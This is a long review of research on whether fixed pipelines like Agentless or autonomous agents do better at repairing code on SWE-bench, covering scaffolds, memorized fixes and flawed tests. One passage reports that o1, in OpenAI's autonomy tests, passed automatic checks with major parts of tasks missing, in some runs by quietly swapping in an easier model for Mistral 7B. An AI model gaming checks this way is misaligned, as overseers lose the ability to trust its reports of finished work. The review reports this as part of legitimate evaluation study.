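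According to Anthropic, the new model still often treated an issue as solved when its patch failed the hidden tests. In some cases it had fixed a symptom instead of the underlying problem, while in others the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. Some successful runs also took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. But results from this approach kept improving, and a year later Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a similarly simple two-tool scaffold.

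Xia and colleagues therefore seem to have been right about the agents they could test in mid-2024. GPT-4o did better when people set the order of the steps. But their results don't show that models in general should not choose their own steps. Within months of the July release, a stronger model with better tools had nearly closed the gap.

### Why OpenAI used Agentless

OpenAI's use of Agentless helped establish the pipeline's reputation, and Xia and colleagues cite it as outside confirmation of their results. When OpenAI released Verified in August 2024, it tested GPT-4o in several open-source scaffolds that had done well on the original leaderboards. Agentless came first, with 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. OpenAI ran each scaffold once, with default or documented settings. The result is useful independent evidence that the pipeline was at least competitive,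 although a single run with untuned settings is a limited test of an agent.

OpenAI had a more practical reason to use Agentless for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) says that o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files, and that OpenAI used Agentless "to compensate". A pipeline suits a model without tools because the model only has to answer questions in text. The choice doesn't show that OpenAI had found pipelines better than agents for models that could use tools.

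OpenAI also scored the models differently. It gave each model five tries per task and averaged the results of the tries that produced a valid patch. If two tries produced no valid patch and one of the other three passed, the task counted as one third solved. This average doesn't measure how well a system picks the best of several patches, which had been a large part of Agentless's success on Lite. On this measure, o1-preview scored 41.3% and the final o1 scored 40.9%. These scores are not directly comparable with the 50.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

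OpenAI reported the o1 scores under "Model Autonomy", the part of its safety testing that covers how far a model can act on its own. A score of about 41% in Agentless is evidence that o1 could find faulty code and write fixes when people had arranged the steps, but it gives little evidence about whether o1 could have arranged them itself.

The same set of safety tests included tasks in which the model had to choose its own actions. OpenAI wrote a simple program that picked Python commands out of the model's answers and ran them. The tasks included setting up a web server that passes requests to OpenAI's models, and installing and running the language model Mistral 7B. The o1 models did well on smaller parts of these tasks and occasionally passed the automatic checks on a whole task. When OpenAI's staff read the records of those passing runs, they found major parts of the task missing. In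 several runs, for example, the model had used an easier language model in place of Mistral 7B. OpenAI counted none of the main tasks as passed.

Those tasks differ from bug repair in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Still, the o1 models resolved about two in five real software issues inside a fixed pipeline but failed longer tasks that they had to organize themselves.

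## Do these repair tasks require exploration or planning?

A fixed pipeline may perform as well as an agent because the tasks give the agent little reason to explore or plan. Exploring means taking actions to find missing information. Planning means working out a series of steps towards a goal and changing them when something goes wrong. Neither helps much if the issue names the faulty file and the fix is three lines long.

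For many SWE-bench tasks, a capable model seems to need very little exploration. Many issues contain clues to the faulty code, most of the repositories fit into one long prompt once a program has trimmed them, and models have often been trained on the same projects. The need for planning is harder to judge, because a model can plan within a single long answer without choosing any actions.

### What the issues give away

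Xia and colleagues compared the issue with the developer's fix by hand for all 300 Lite tasks and recorded how much help each issue gave.

| What the issue contains | Share of Lite tasks |
|---|---|
| The exact fix, as code | 4.3% |
| Every step of the fix, in words | 9.7% |
| A suggested fix that differs from the developer's | 5.0% |
| Too little information to solve the task | 10.0% |
| The file to change | About half |
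| The exact lines to change | Under 10% |

A user reporting the comma bug might write that `export.py` should put quotation marks around each name, which leaves the repair system almost nothing to find out. Another user might only complain that "Smith, Anna" takes up two columns, and then the system has to find the code itself.

Issues with too little information are hard for any design. Some omit the name that the hidden tests use for a new function, or the exact wording of an error message. Others include two proposed solutions, only one of which passes the tests. Searching the repository rarely helps, because the developer chose the missing detail after the issue was written.

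Some issues contain the exact fix, but that doesn't explain how Agentless kept up with the agents, since it ranked the same on the 249 tasks left after the researchers' clean-up. Those tasks still included the issues that describe every step of the fix in words and the many that name the file to change, so even the cleaned-up set was an easy test of searching.

Within those 249 tasks, the researchers compared systems by the kind of clue the issue gave about which code to change. Solve rates were highest when the issue described the location in words, and next highest when it included a stack trace, an error printout that lists the lines of code running when the program crashed. Agentless did about as well as the leading closed-source agents on both kinds of issue, and on issues that contained only useful search keywords. When the issue gave no clue, solve rates were lowest and the closed-source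 agents did better than Agentless.

This result favours agents, which can follow a function call from one file to the next until they reach the fault. Xia and colleagues themselves credit the agents' search tools. But the evidence is indirect, because better models or more attempts could again explain the closed systems' lead.

Newer models also succeed mainly on bugs that need little searching. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, examined 61 bugs that models had fixed. Of these, 49 needed changes in only one file, and 35 came with a specific case that triggers the bug. *BenchChecker* concludes that models handle self-contained bugs well but have difficulty when a fix depends on how several files interact.

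SWE-agent, which gives the model control, still fixed none of the 36 bugs that *BenchChecker* rates as hard when it ran with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It fixed 16 of 27 easy bugs and 21 of 65 medium ones. With Llama-4, a weaker model from Meta, it also fixed none of the hard bugs. Exploration and planning may well help with hard bugs, but a bug that no system can fix adds nothing to any system's score. With models of this strength, the benchmark therefore compares pipelines and agents mostly on easier bugs, where the differences between them matter least.

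### The whole repository in one prompt

Agents explore because their designers assume that a model can't take in its whole environment at once. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Putting It All into Context* that this assumption needn't hold for repository repair, where every file is available from the start. They tested how well a model would do if it received all the code in one prompt instead of searching for it.

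They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts prompts of up to two million tokens. The full repository fits within that limit for only 21.2% of the Verified tasks. Removing tests, files in other languages, comments and docstrings raised the share to 85.0%. For the rest, the model ranked files and folders by relevance, using only their names and the issue. The program then added files in that order until the prompt was full. The final prompts included the files that needed changes in 98.8% of tasks.

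The model then did all the repair work in one answer. The prompt's instructions were to copy out the relevant code, reason step by step about the bug and write a Search/Replace edit.

```
ranking = model("Rank these files by relevance", issue, file names)
code    = files in that order, trimmed, until the prompt is full
patches = eight answers from model("Restate the relevant code,
          reason step by step, write the edit", issue, code)
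submit the patch that wins Agentless's tests and vote
```

In a second version, the model that read the whole repository only picked out six files, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the patch from those. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote better code but couldn't accept prompts as long as the first model's.

For comparison, they ran Agentless, with eight patches instead of its usual 40, and CodeAct, the agent from OpenHands. For CodeAct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they used published scores instead of running it. The table gives the resolve rates on Verified.

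| Model that writes the patch | Agentless | CodeAct | One prompt | Two-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 30.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0% | 18.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.2% | 58.0% | Not tested | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 46.4% | 50.8% | Not reported |

Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved about half of the tasks without opening a file, running a search or seeing a test result, so at least those tasks did not require exploration. With this model, the three designs scored within 4.4 points of one another, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 500 tasks.

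The agent CodeAct's low score with Gemini 1.5 Pro may be partly due to a poor fit with the model, which makes the result less informative. Agentless at first resolved only 11.0% with the same model, because the program often couldn't read the model's answers. After the researchers fixed those steps, it resolved 32.0%. But they ran CodeAct with its ordinary settings, except that they turned off web browsing.

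Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception. It did 9.4 points better as an agent than in the two-step version, and 12.8 points better than in Agentless. Both gaps are larger than the six or so points that chance could explain. The two-step version wrote at least one correct patch among its eight for 59.2% of tasks, about the same as the agent's score. So Claude could write a correct patch for about as many tasks without exploring, but the pipeline often submitted a wrong one. An agent that can run code has more chances to notice that a patch is wrong, which might explain some of its lead.

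### The human work that remained

In the one-prompt method, which Jiang and colleagues describe as free of scaffolding, people still made most of the decisions. They decided what to delete from the repository, had the model rank the files, wrote the instructions for the answer, set the number of patches at eight and took the selection procedure from Agentless. The model couldn't ask for more information or test its own patch.

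The instructions made a large difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, without the final selection step, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32% with the full prompt and 9% when the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step. Other changes mattered less:

| Change to the prompt | Resolved, of 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 32 |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 9 |
| No copying out of relevant code | 28 |
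| No index of the files | 27 |
| Comments and documentation strings left in | 27 |

The large drop without step-by-step reasoning suggests that the tasks require some planning, even when the model has all the code. The model has to work out the cause, decide what to change and consider how the change affects other code. For the comma bug, it might notice that the log messages also use `join_fields` and decide to edit `export.py` instead. This is a kind of planning, although the model takes no actions and the prompt lays out the main stages. Agentless leaves room for the same kind of reasoning in each of its steps, so a pipeline's success doesn't show that its model did no planning.

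Agentless narrows down the code in stages, which suited GPT-4o because it had found the right location less often when it saw complete files instead of skeletons. In the experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro coped better with long prompts. When each method could keep six files, a single call with the trimmed repository missed the right files in 75 of the 500 tasks, compared with 88 for the Agentless file search. A vote over eight calls reduced the misses to 62. The human-designed search had become a slight handicap at this step, and a better model could do without it.

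Long prompts still caused some difficulty. With prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32% of tasks when the files that needed changes came first, 28% when they were in random positions and 26% when they came last. The researchers see this as support for ranking the files, but if the sample was about 100 tasks, gaps this small could be due to chance.

Cost was a bigger drawback. The long prompts cost about $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless with eight patches. Reusing the stored part of a prompt could cut this to about $0.73 for someone who asks many questions about the same codebase. So exploration can be worthwhile even when a model can do without it, because a model that explores reads only a small part of the code.

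### Why another long-prompt test failed

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. They took 100 tasks from Verified and built prompts of 64,000 tokens, much shorter than Jiang and colleagues' prompts. A keyword search supplied most of the code, and the researchers added every file that the developer's fix had changed, so the model never had to find a file outside the prompt. Each model then had to write a patch in one go.

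Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, resolved 7% of the tasks. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, resolved none, but it resolved 31% of the 100 tasks when run as an agent in mini-SWE-agent. It was the only model the researchers tested both ways.

That is a large advantage for the agent, but finding the right files can't explain it, because the long prompt already contained them. The answer format may explain much of it. Many patches failed because they had wrong line numbers or referred to files that didn't exist. The answers were standard diffs, in which each block of changes starts with a header giving its position and length. If the header is wrong, a program may be unable to apply the patch, even if the new code is correct. An agent avoids this problem because it edits the files directly and gets an error message if an edit fails. Jiang and colleagues avoided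 it too, since a Search/Replace edit needs no line numbers.

The agent also had the advantage of working with less text at a time. A whole run usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by breaking a task into short steps, though they note that the longer runs may have involved harder bugs. Agentless also breaks the task into short steps, but people choose the steps. The result is therefore evidence against putting everything into one prompt, but it doesn't favour agents over pipelines in general.

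Raju and colleagues also take their result as a sign of the limits of current models in general, but two small models are too little evidence for that. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 51% of a different sample of 100 Verified tasks, with much longer prompts and before any selection among patches. The same model solved only 22% of tasks on LongSWE-bench, a separate long-prompt benchmark that Raju and colleagues cite. The tasks and prompts differed, so the gap has no single explanation, but it suggests that results with long prompts depend heavily on the details of the test. Running one strong model with and without the agent's loop, on the same tasks and with the same edit format, would better measure what the loop adds.

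### Remembering the code instead of searching it

A task also requires less exploration if the model learned about the repository in training. The SWE-bench projects are popular and public, so their code, issues and even fixes may be in a model's training data.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested whether models could identify a file to change without seeing the code or a list of files. They gave ten models only the project's name and the issue text, and asked each for the exact path of one file that needed a change. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The issue mentioned the path in 27% of the tasks, but o3 was still right on 70% of the rest.

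Accuracy was lower on 245 similar tasks that Liang and colleagues collected from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. The best models named the right file in a little over half of them. Accuracy also fell on more recent issues from the SWE-bench projects themselves. The researchers conclude that the models had partly memorized the benchmark and were especially familiar with its 12 projects.

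A model could name the right file without having memorized a particular fix. Someone who had worked for years on Django, a web framework that supplies many of the tasks, could often guess the file from a description of the bug. Less predictable file names could also partly explain the lower scores on other projects. Whether the model has memorized the fix or is familiar with the project, it is using knowledge it had before the task began, so it needs less exploration.

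In a second test, the researchers checked whether the models had memorized the fixes themselves. They showed each model the code just before a changed block and asked it to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one block of the developer's fix word for word on 31.6% of the Verified tasks. The two versions of GPT-4o did so on about 18%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12.1%. Some of these blocks may be short enough for a good programmer to write without having seen them, so the figures probably overstate how many fixes the models had memorized.

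Memory may help Agentless more than it helps an agent, because the pipeline's first step, picking files by name, closely resembles the file-naming test. The version of GPT-4o that Agentless used could name the right file for 62% of Verified tasks without a list to choose from. A model that remembers the right file gives the pipeline a good start and reduces the benefit of an agent's freedom to keep looking. *BenchChecker* reports that a model with a memorized patch may still apply it to the wrong code when it misjudges the location, so neither design can rely on memory alone.

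### What agents do when the code looks unfamiliar

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much agents rely on this kind of familiarity by disguising repositories without changing what the code does. A program renamed files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and reordered the functions in the relevant files. A model then rewrote the code near the bug and reworded the issue. The agent, mini-SWE-agent, worked on the disguised version, and the program translated its patch back for the usual tests.

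| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, disguised | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

The researchers ran three models on all 500 tasks, but ran the Gemini model only on the 300 with the strongest signs of memorization, which may be why its performance fell the most. Changing the names caused most of the models' decline, while rewording the issue made little or no difference.

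The agents responded mostly by exploring more. For the two models whose actions the researchers broke down in detail, over 80% of the extra actions were moving around the repository, searching, reading and trying out code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original repository and 217 with the disguised one, and submitted the same patch both times. DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored the most and its performance dropped the least, which suggests that exploration can partly replace memory, though it takes more actions.

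Some of the drop might come from the disguise itself. Any programmer can guess roughly what the code does from a name like `QuerySet`, even without having seen it before, whereas `LedgerSuite` is misleading. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after its release, which it could hardly have memorized. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But a drop of the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which could easily go unnoticed, so this check is reassuring but not conclusive.

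These results are evidence against using ordinary SWE-bench scores to decide whether exploration matters. Familiar names let an agent skip much of the search that distinguishes it from a pipeline. On unfamiliar code, the ability to search should help more, and a pipeline that picks three files from their names should do worse. Chen and colleagues tested only an agent, so this is still a prediction. Running Agentless on the same disguised repositories would test it directly.

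### When the tests give the wrong grade

SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes pass bad patches and fail good ones, and such errors could distort a comparison between pipelines and agents.

Bad patches pass when the tests don't check enough. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes an analysis of three systems on Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. It also describes an earlier analysis in which researchers read 251 patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. The issue contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. Xia and colleagues counted 14% on Lite, less than half as many, though the samples were different and both counts depend on human judgment.

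Incorrect patches that pass the tests don't obviously favour either design. If 7.8% of passes were wrong for both, Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lose about 20 of its 254 fixes on Verified and Anthropic's agent about 19 of its 245, leaving the pipeline's nine-task lead almost unchanged. The lead would disappear if the pipeline's error rate were about four percentage points higher than the agent's, but the agent's rate could just as well be the higher one. This uncertainty is another reason not to read much into such a small gap.

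Good patches fail when the tests require something that isn't in the issue. In OpenAI's February 2026 audit of Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In one, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix with any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for changes that the issue didn't describe. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other faults that the developer had fixed at the same time.

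About 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, are flawed. They lower the scores of both pipelines and agents, because exploring can't reveal a name that the developer hasn't chosen yet. But they could hide only a little of the difference between the designs. If neither system solved any of the 82, Agentless would score 60.8% on the remaining tasks and Anthropic's agent 58.6%, widening the gap from 1.8 points to 2.2.

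However, a model that has seen the developer's fix may already know details missing from the issue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks over up to 15 turns, using the answers to guide its questions. All three reproduced details of some fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one exactly, including the line numbers.

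A name the model recalls can help a pipeline and an agent equally, because either one can put it in a patch. Such recall makes a high score weaker evidence of planning in both. An agent that goes straight to the right file and writes the expected name may seem to have planned well when it has only remembered the answer.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In its 2026 audit of Verified, it reported that memorized fixes were much rarer on Pro and that no model could reproduce a complete one. Within eight months, the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited Pro with an automated process that checked the models' attempts and failure records for signs of flawed grading. The rise in scores alone does not favour fixed pipelines or autonomous agents, because better models, better scaffolds and faults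 in the benchmark could all have contributed.

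## Do fixed pipelines still keep up with agents in 2025 and 2026?

Agents have mostly beaten the fixed pipeline Agentless since 2025, but the gap depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, Agentless finished two to six points behind four agents on a set of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4 scored almost 20 points higher as an agent than in a cut-down version of the pipeline, while some weaker models did better in the pipeline. The newest agents also use the newest models, so the best evidence comes from running one model in several scaffolds.

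### GPT-5 in five scaffolds

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measures which code a system reads, as well as whether its patch passes the tests. Its 1,136 tasks span eight programming languages and come from four earlier benchmarks, including Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Its developers favored tasks that few systems had solved and whose fixes touched several distant files. They ran GPT-5 in five scaffolds on a subset of 500 tasks.

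Expert programmers marked the code a system should read by starting from the developer's fix and tracing the functions and classes it depended on. They then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and let it write five patches. If at least one passed the tests, they counted the marked code as sufficient, and a second person cut anything redundant. This took about 40 minutes per issue.

The researchers also recorded the code each system opened, and asked it to list the files and line numbers its patch was based on before it submitted the patch. They compared this list with the code the experts had marked. Recall is the share of the experts' code that appears on the system's list, and precision is the share of the system's list that the experts had also marked. For the comma bug, the experts might mark two functions, `export_customers` and `join_fields`. A system that listed `export_customers` and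 three unrelated functions would have a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1/4.

The table shows results for blocks (whole functions and classes) and for single lines. mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while Prometheus, the most elaborate of the five, lets the model search a graph of the connections within the repository.

| Scaffold, with GPT-5 | Resolved | Block recall | Block precision | Line recall | Line precision |
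|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 45.2% | 0.328 | 0.344 | 0.461 | 0.318 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 47.2% | 0.645 | 0.369 | 0.606 | 0.301 |
| SWE-agent | 49.0% | 0.625 | 0.312 | 0.476 | 0.228 |
| OpenHands | 49.0% | 0.505 | 0.283 | 0.472 | 0.203 |
| Prometheus | 51.2% | 0.646 | 0.258 | 0.584 | 0.195 |

Agentless found only half as many of the relevant functions and classes as mini-SWE-agent, yet it resolved just ten fewer tasks. It came much closer to the agents at finding individual relevant lines, possibly because the pipeline shows the model short excerpts around the likely edits, which can include the important lines without covering whole functions. Its limits may also have been too tight for these tasks, since the experts marked code in an average of four files per task across the full benchmark and Agentless kept three in its 2024 settings.

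So the pipeline got a similar score in a different way. GPT-5 may have guessed what the missing code did, or some fixes may have needed less code than the experts marked.

Agentless came last, but the differences are small. Prometheus led it by 6.0 points, which is right at the limit of what chance could produce with 500 tasks, and the other three agents led it by only 2.0 to 3.8 points.

The researchers also had to adapt the pipeline to run on these tasks. Its prompts had contained Python examples, so they made the program detect each project's main language and insert a matching example. Their listed settings for Agentless omit how many patches it chose from, which makes it hard to compare the effort behind the scores. *CONTEXTBENCH* reports costs only for mini-SWE-agent, which cost $0.45 per task with GPT-5.

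The researchers suspect that developers have over-engineered their scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent had the best balance of recall and precision for files and blocks, although the other scaffolds had more specialized search tools. They compare this to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human insight.

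Their suspicion fits the search results better than the repair results. Prometheus resolved the most tasks even though it had the lowest precision. Reading useful code outside the experts' compact selection also lowers precision, so low precision doesn't always mean wasted reading.

Changing the model had a bigger effect than changing the scaffold. Within mini-SWE-agent, the resolve rate ranged from 36.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 16.6-point range is nearly three times the range across the five scaffolds.

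### Other models tested both ways

OpenAI found a much larger gap with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025. In the *o3-mini system card*, the model resolved 39% of 477 Verified tasks in Agentless and 61% in an internal scaffold with tools for editing and debugging. The older o1 resolved 48% in Agentless, which was more than o3-mini resolved there but less than o3-mini resolved with tools.

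A gap of 22 points is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison wasn't fully controlled. The version of o3-mini that used tools differed slightly from the one in Agentless. OpenAI also averaged the results of separate tries, as it did with o1, up to five in Agentless and four with tools. The pipeline therefore got no benefit from choosing among its patches.

Other same-model comparisons come from the release of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NVIDIA's copy of the model's documentation, *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct*, lists Verified scores for models that wrote a single patch in Agentless without running tests. The table compares five of these scores with the published agent scores for the same models.

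| Model | Agentless, one patch, no tests | Agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | 19.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 14.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | 13.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | -5.0 points |

A full pipeline with many patches and tests would probably have scored higher. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi-Dev* that their own model's score rose from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4% with 40 of each. A similar 12-point gain would nearly close the gap between pipeline and agent for Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1, but Claude Opus 4 would still do better as an agent.

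Two larger experiments ran Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands with the same set of models. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used 300 recent Python issues from a new benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. They allowed each agent one run, with at most 60 rounds for OpenHands and 100 model calls for SWE-agent. Agentless produced one set of locations and one patch, again without tests.

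| Model | Agentless | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.67% | 10.00% | 7.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.00% | 16.33% | 11.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.33% | 15.33% | 13.00% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.33% | 17.67% | 17.67% |

Averaged over the four models, Agentless resolved 12.1% of tasks, OpenHands 12.3% and SWE-agent 14.8%. The Agentless pipeline nearly matched OpenHands even without its testing and voting steps. Its scores varied little between models, whereas OpenHands scored more than twice as high with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with GPT-4o.

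The agents' lead with Claude is slightly larger than chance would normally produce, but formatting errors may explain part of it. Claude's patches could be applied to the code 68% of the time with Agentless, compared with 84% with OpenHands.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) tests nine models on seven other languages, including Java, Rust and C++. It also removes patch selection from Agentless, because running tests across so many languages would have taken too much work, and replaces the code skeletons with full files. In the original experiments, using full files had made GPT-4o worse at finding the right code. The table gives the total number of tasks resolved across the seven languages, calculated from the published rates.

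| Model | Agentless, of 1,632 | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 | 40 | 47 |
| o1 | 103 | 92 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 53 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 115 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 | 137 | 151 |

The best design depended on the model. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 resolved more tasks in the pipeline, although some of those leads are small enough to be due to chance. Both Claude models did clearly better as agents. These results don't support a general rule that agents do better on new languages, although *Multi-SWE-bench* attributes the best scores to the agents' more flexible workflow.

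On the 500 Python tasks from Verified, the pipeline beat both agents with eight of the nine models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was again the exception, resolving 44.6% of the tasks in Agentless and 52.2% in OpenHands. Some of the agent scores are so low that the model probably couldn't operate the scaffold at all. DeepSeek-R1, for example, resolved 42.2% in Agentless but 2.0% in SWE-agent. That gap is weak evidence of how well R1 repairs code, but it shows that a pipeline can get useful work from a model that makes a poor agent.

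### The best pipeline scores on Verified

The best published pipeline scores have kept rising, but agent scores have risen faster. OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o in Agentless in August 2024. The table compares later pipeline results, which Yang and colleagues collected for the Kimi-Dev paper, with agent results from about the same time.

| Period | Pipeline | Agent | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
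| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, 53.0% | Yes |
| Late 2024 | o1, 48.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, 53.0% | No |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini, high effort, 49.3% | o3-mini with OpenAI's tools, 61% | Yes, but perhaps with different settings |
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 49.2% | o3-mini with OpenAI's tools, 61% | No |
| Spring 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 57.6% | o3, 69.1% | No |
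| Later in 2025 | Kimi-Dev, 60.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% | No |

The best pipeline score rose by about 10 points over this period and the best agent score by about 24. Much of that difference could come from the models. The pipeline results include no OpenAI or Anthropic model newer than o3-mini, so they don't show what a pipeline could have scored with o3 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

According to Yang and colleagues, all the pipeline scores in the table come from runs with 40 patches and 40 tests. That may not be true of the scores for OpenAI's models, because the 48% OpenAI reports for o1 is an average over separate tries. If the table's o1 and o3-mini scores are also averages, a full pipeline might have scored higher.

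The o3 score comes from a chart that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models, and o3 presumably used tools. The same chart lists o3-mini at 49.3%, which matches its pipeline score. Readers who compare the two models on this chart could therefore mistake the effect of a new scaffold for progress from o3-mini to o3.

There is less evidence about the newest models because researchers have begun to leave pipelines out of their comparisons. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) presents a system that uses bug reproduction tests to guide agents. It compares the system with mini-SWE-agent and Live-SWE-agent (the newer project from the group behind Agentless) on five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with any fixed pipeline. Agents probably outperform pipelines with these models too, but studies without a pipeline baseline can't show by how much.

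### Does the choice of scaffold matter less now?

The gap between open scaffolds may have narrowed as models improved. With GPT-4o on Lite in 2024, open systems scored from 18.33% (SWE-agent) to 32.00% (Agentless). With GPT-5 on the ContextBench tasks, the five scores ranged from 45.2% to 51.2%.

```
GPT-4o, Lite:           32.00 - 18.33 = 13.7 points
GPT-5, ContextBench:    51.2  - 45.2  =  6.0 points

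SWE-agent minus Agentless
GPT-4o, Lite:           18.33 - 32.00 = -13.7 points
GPT-5, ContextBench:    49.0  - 45.2  =  +3.8 points
```

The two systems that appear in both comparisons also swapped ranks. A natural explanation is that GPT-4o needed a workflow designed by people, while GPT-5 can do well in almost any reasonable scaffold.

However, the tasks were very different. Lite contains Python bugs whose known fix changes only one file, while ContextBench favours fixes spread over several files and includes seven other languages. Its developers also preferred tasks that few earlier systems had solved. If most of those systems were agents, this choice could have removed many of the tasks that agents do well on and made the pipeline look closer to the agents than it is.

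The scaffolds also differed. Two of the five systems in the newer comparison, mini-SWE-agent and Prometheus, had no counterpart in the older one, and SWE-agent and Agentless had changed since 2024. A fair test would run GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the same versions of the same scaffolds, on the same tasks.

A model's score can still vary widely with its scaffold. In OpenAI's chart, its open model gpt-oss-120b scores 62.4% on Verified, but it scored only 26% on the public SWE-bench leaderboard with a different scaffold. The gap may have narrowed for models like GPT-5 that can work with many kinds of tools, but not for models that depend on a particular set-up.

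Systems with similar totals can also solve very different sets of tasks. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) compares the Verified results of Agentless, OpenHands and Anthropic's simple agent, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agentless solved 30 tasks that neither agent did, and the three systems together solved 335, or 67% of the benchmark.

These 30 tasks also imply that the two systems got different results on at least 51 tasks, so the pipeline's nine-task lead over Anthropic's agent could easily have been luck.

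The 30 tasks don't prove that the pipeline had a special strength, though, because a third agent might have added as many new solutions as Agentless did. Although the two agents were very similar, OpenHands solved 60 tasks that Anthropic's agent missed and failed on 40 that Anthropic's agent solved.

### Where a fixed order of steps fails

A fixed pipeline has the most trouble when nobody can know in advance which steps a task will need, as with some fixes that involve many files. Suppose the shop's developers want `join_fields` to take a new setting for quotation marks, which eight other functions must then pass. If Agentless misses one of the eight when it picks the places to edit, no later step can add it. An agent can change the function, run the tests and use the error messages to find any callers it missed.

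*Multi-SWE-bench* has some evidence for this. When the developer's fix changed a single file, Agentless did better than both SWE-agent and OpenHands in five of the seven languages. Hard issues, which annotators thought would take a person over an hour, usually involved more files. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agentless resolved 5 of the 608 hard issues outside Python, while SWE-agent resolved 17 and OpenHands 19, so even the agents failed on about 97% of them.

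On SWE-bench-Live, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file. Its rate fell below 10% when the fix touched three or more files or more than 100 lines, and it solved no task that touched seven or more files. Zhang and colleagues give this breakdown only for the agent, so we can't tell whether a pipeline's performance falls faster as fixes get larger. Their results do show that letting the model choose its steps was far from enough to solve large tasks in early 2025.

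Fixes that take several rounds are also hard for a pipeline. Yang and colleagues argue that Agentless adapts poorly when a task needs a series of small updates that each depend on the last. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, Agentless found the right files more often than OpenHands but, having found them, produced a working fix less often. One possible reason is that the pipeline's model never sees a test result. The missing patch selection could also explain part of the difference.

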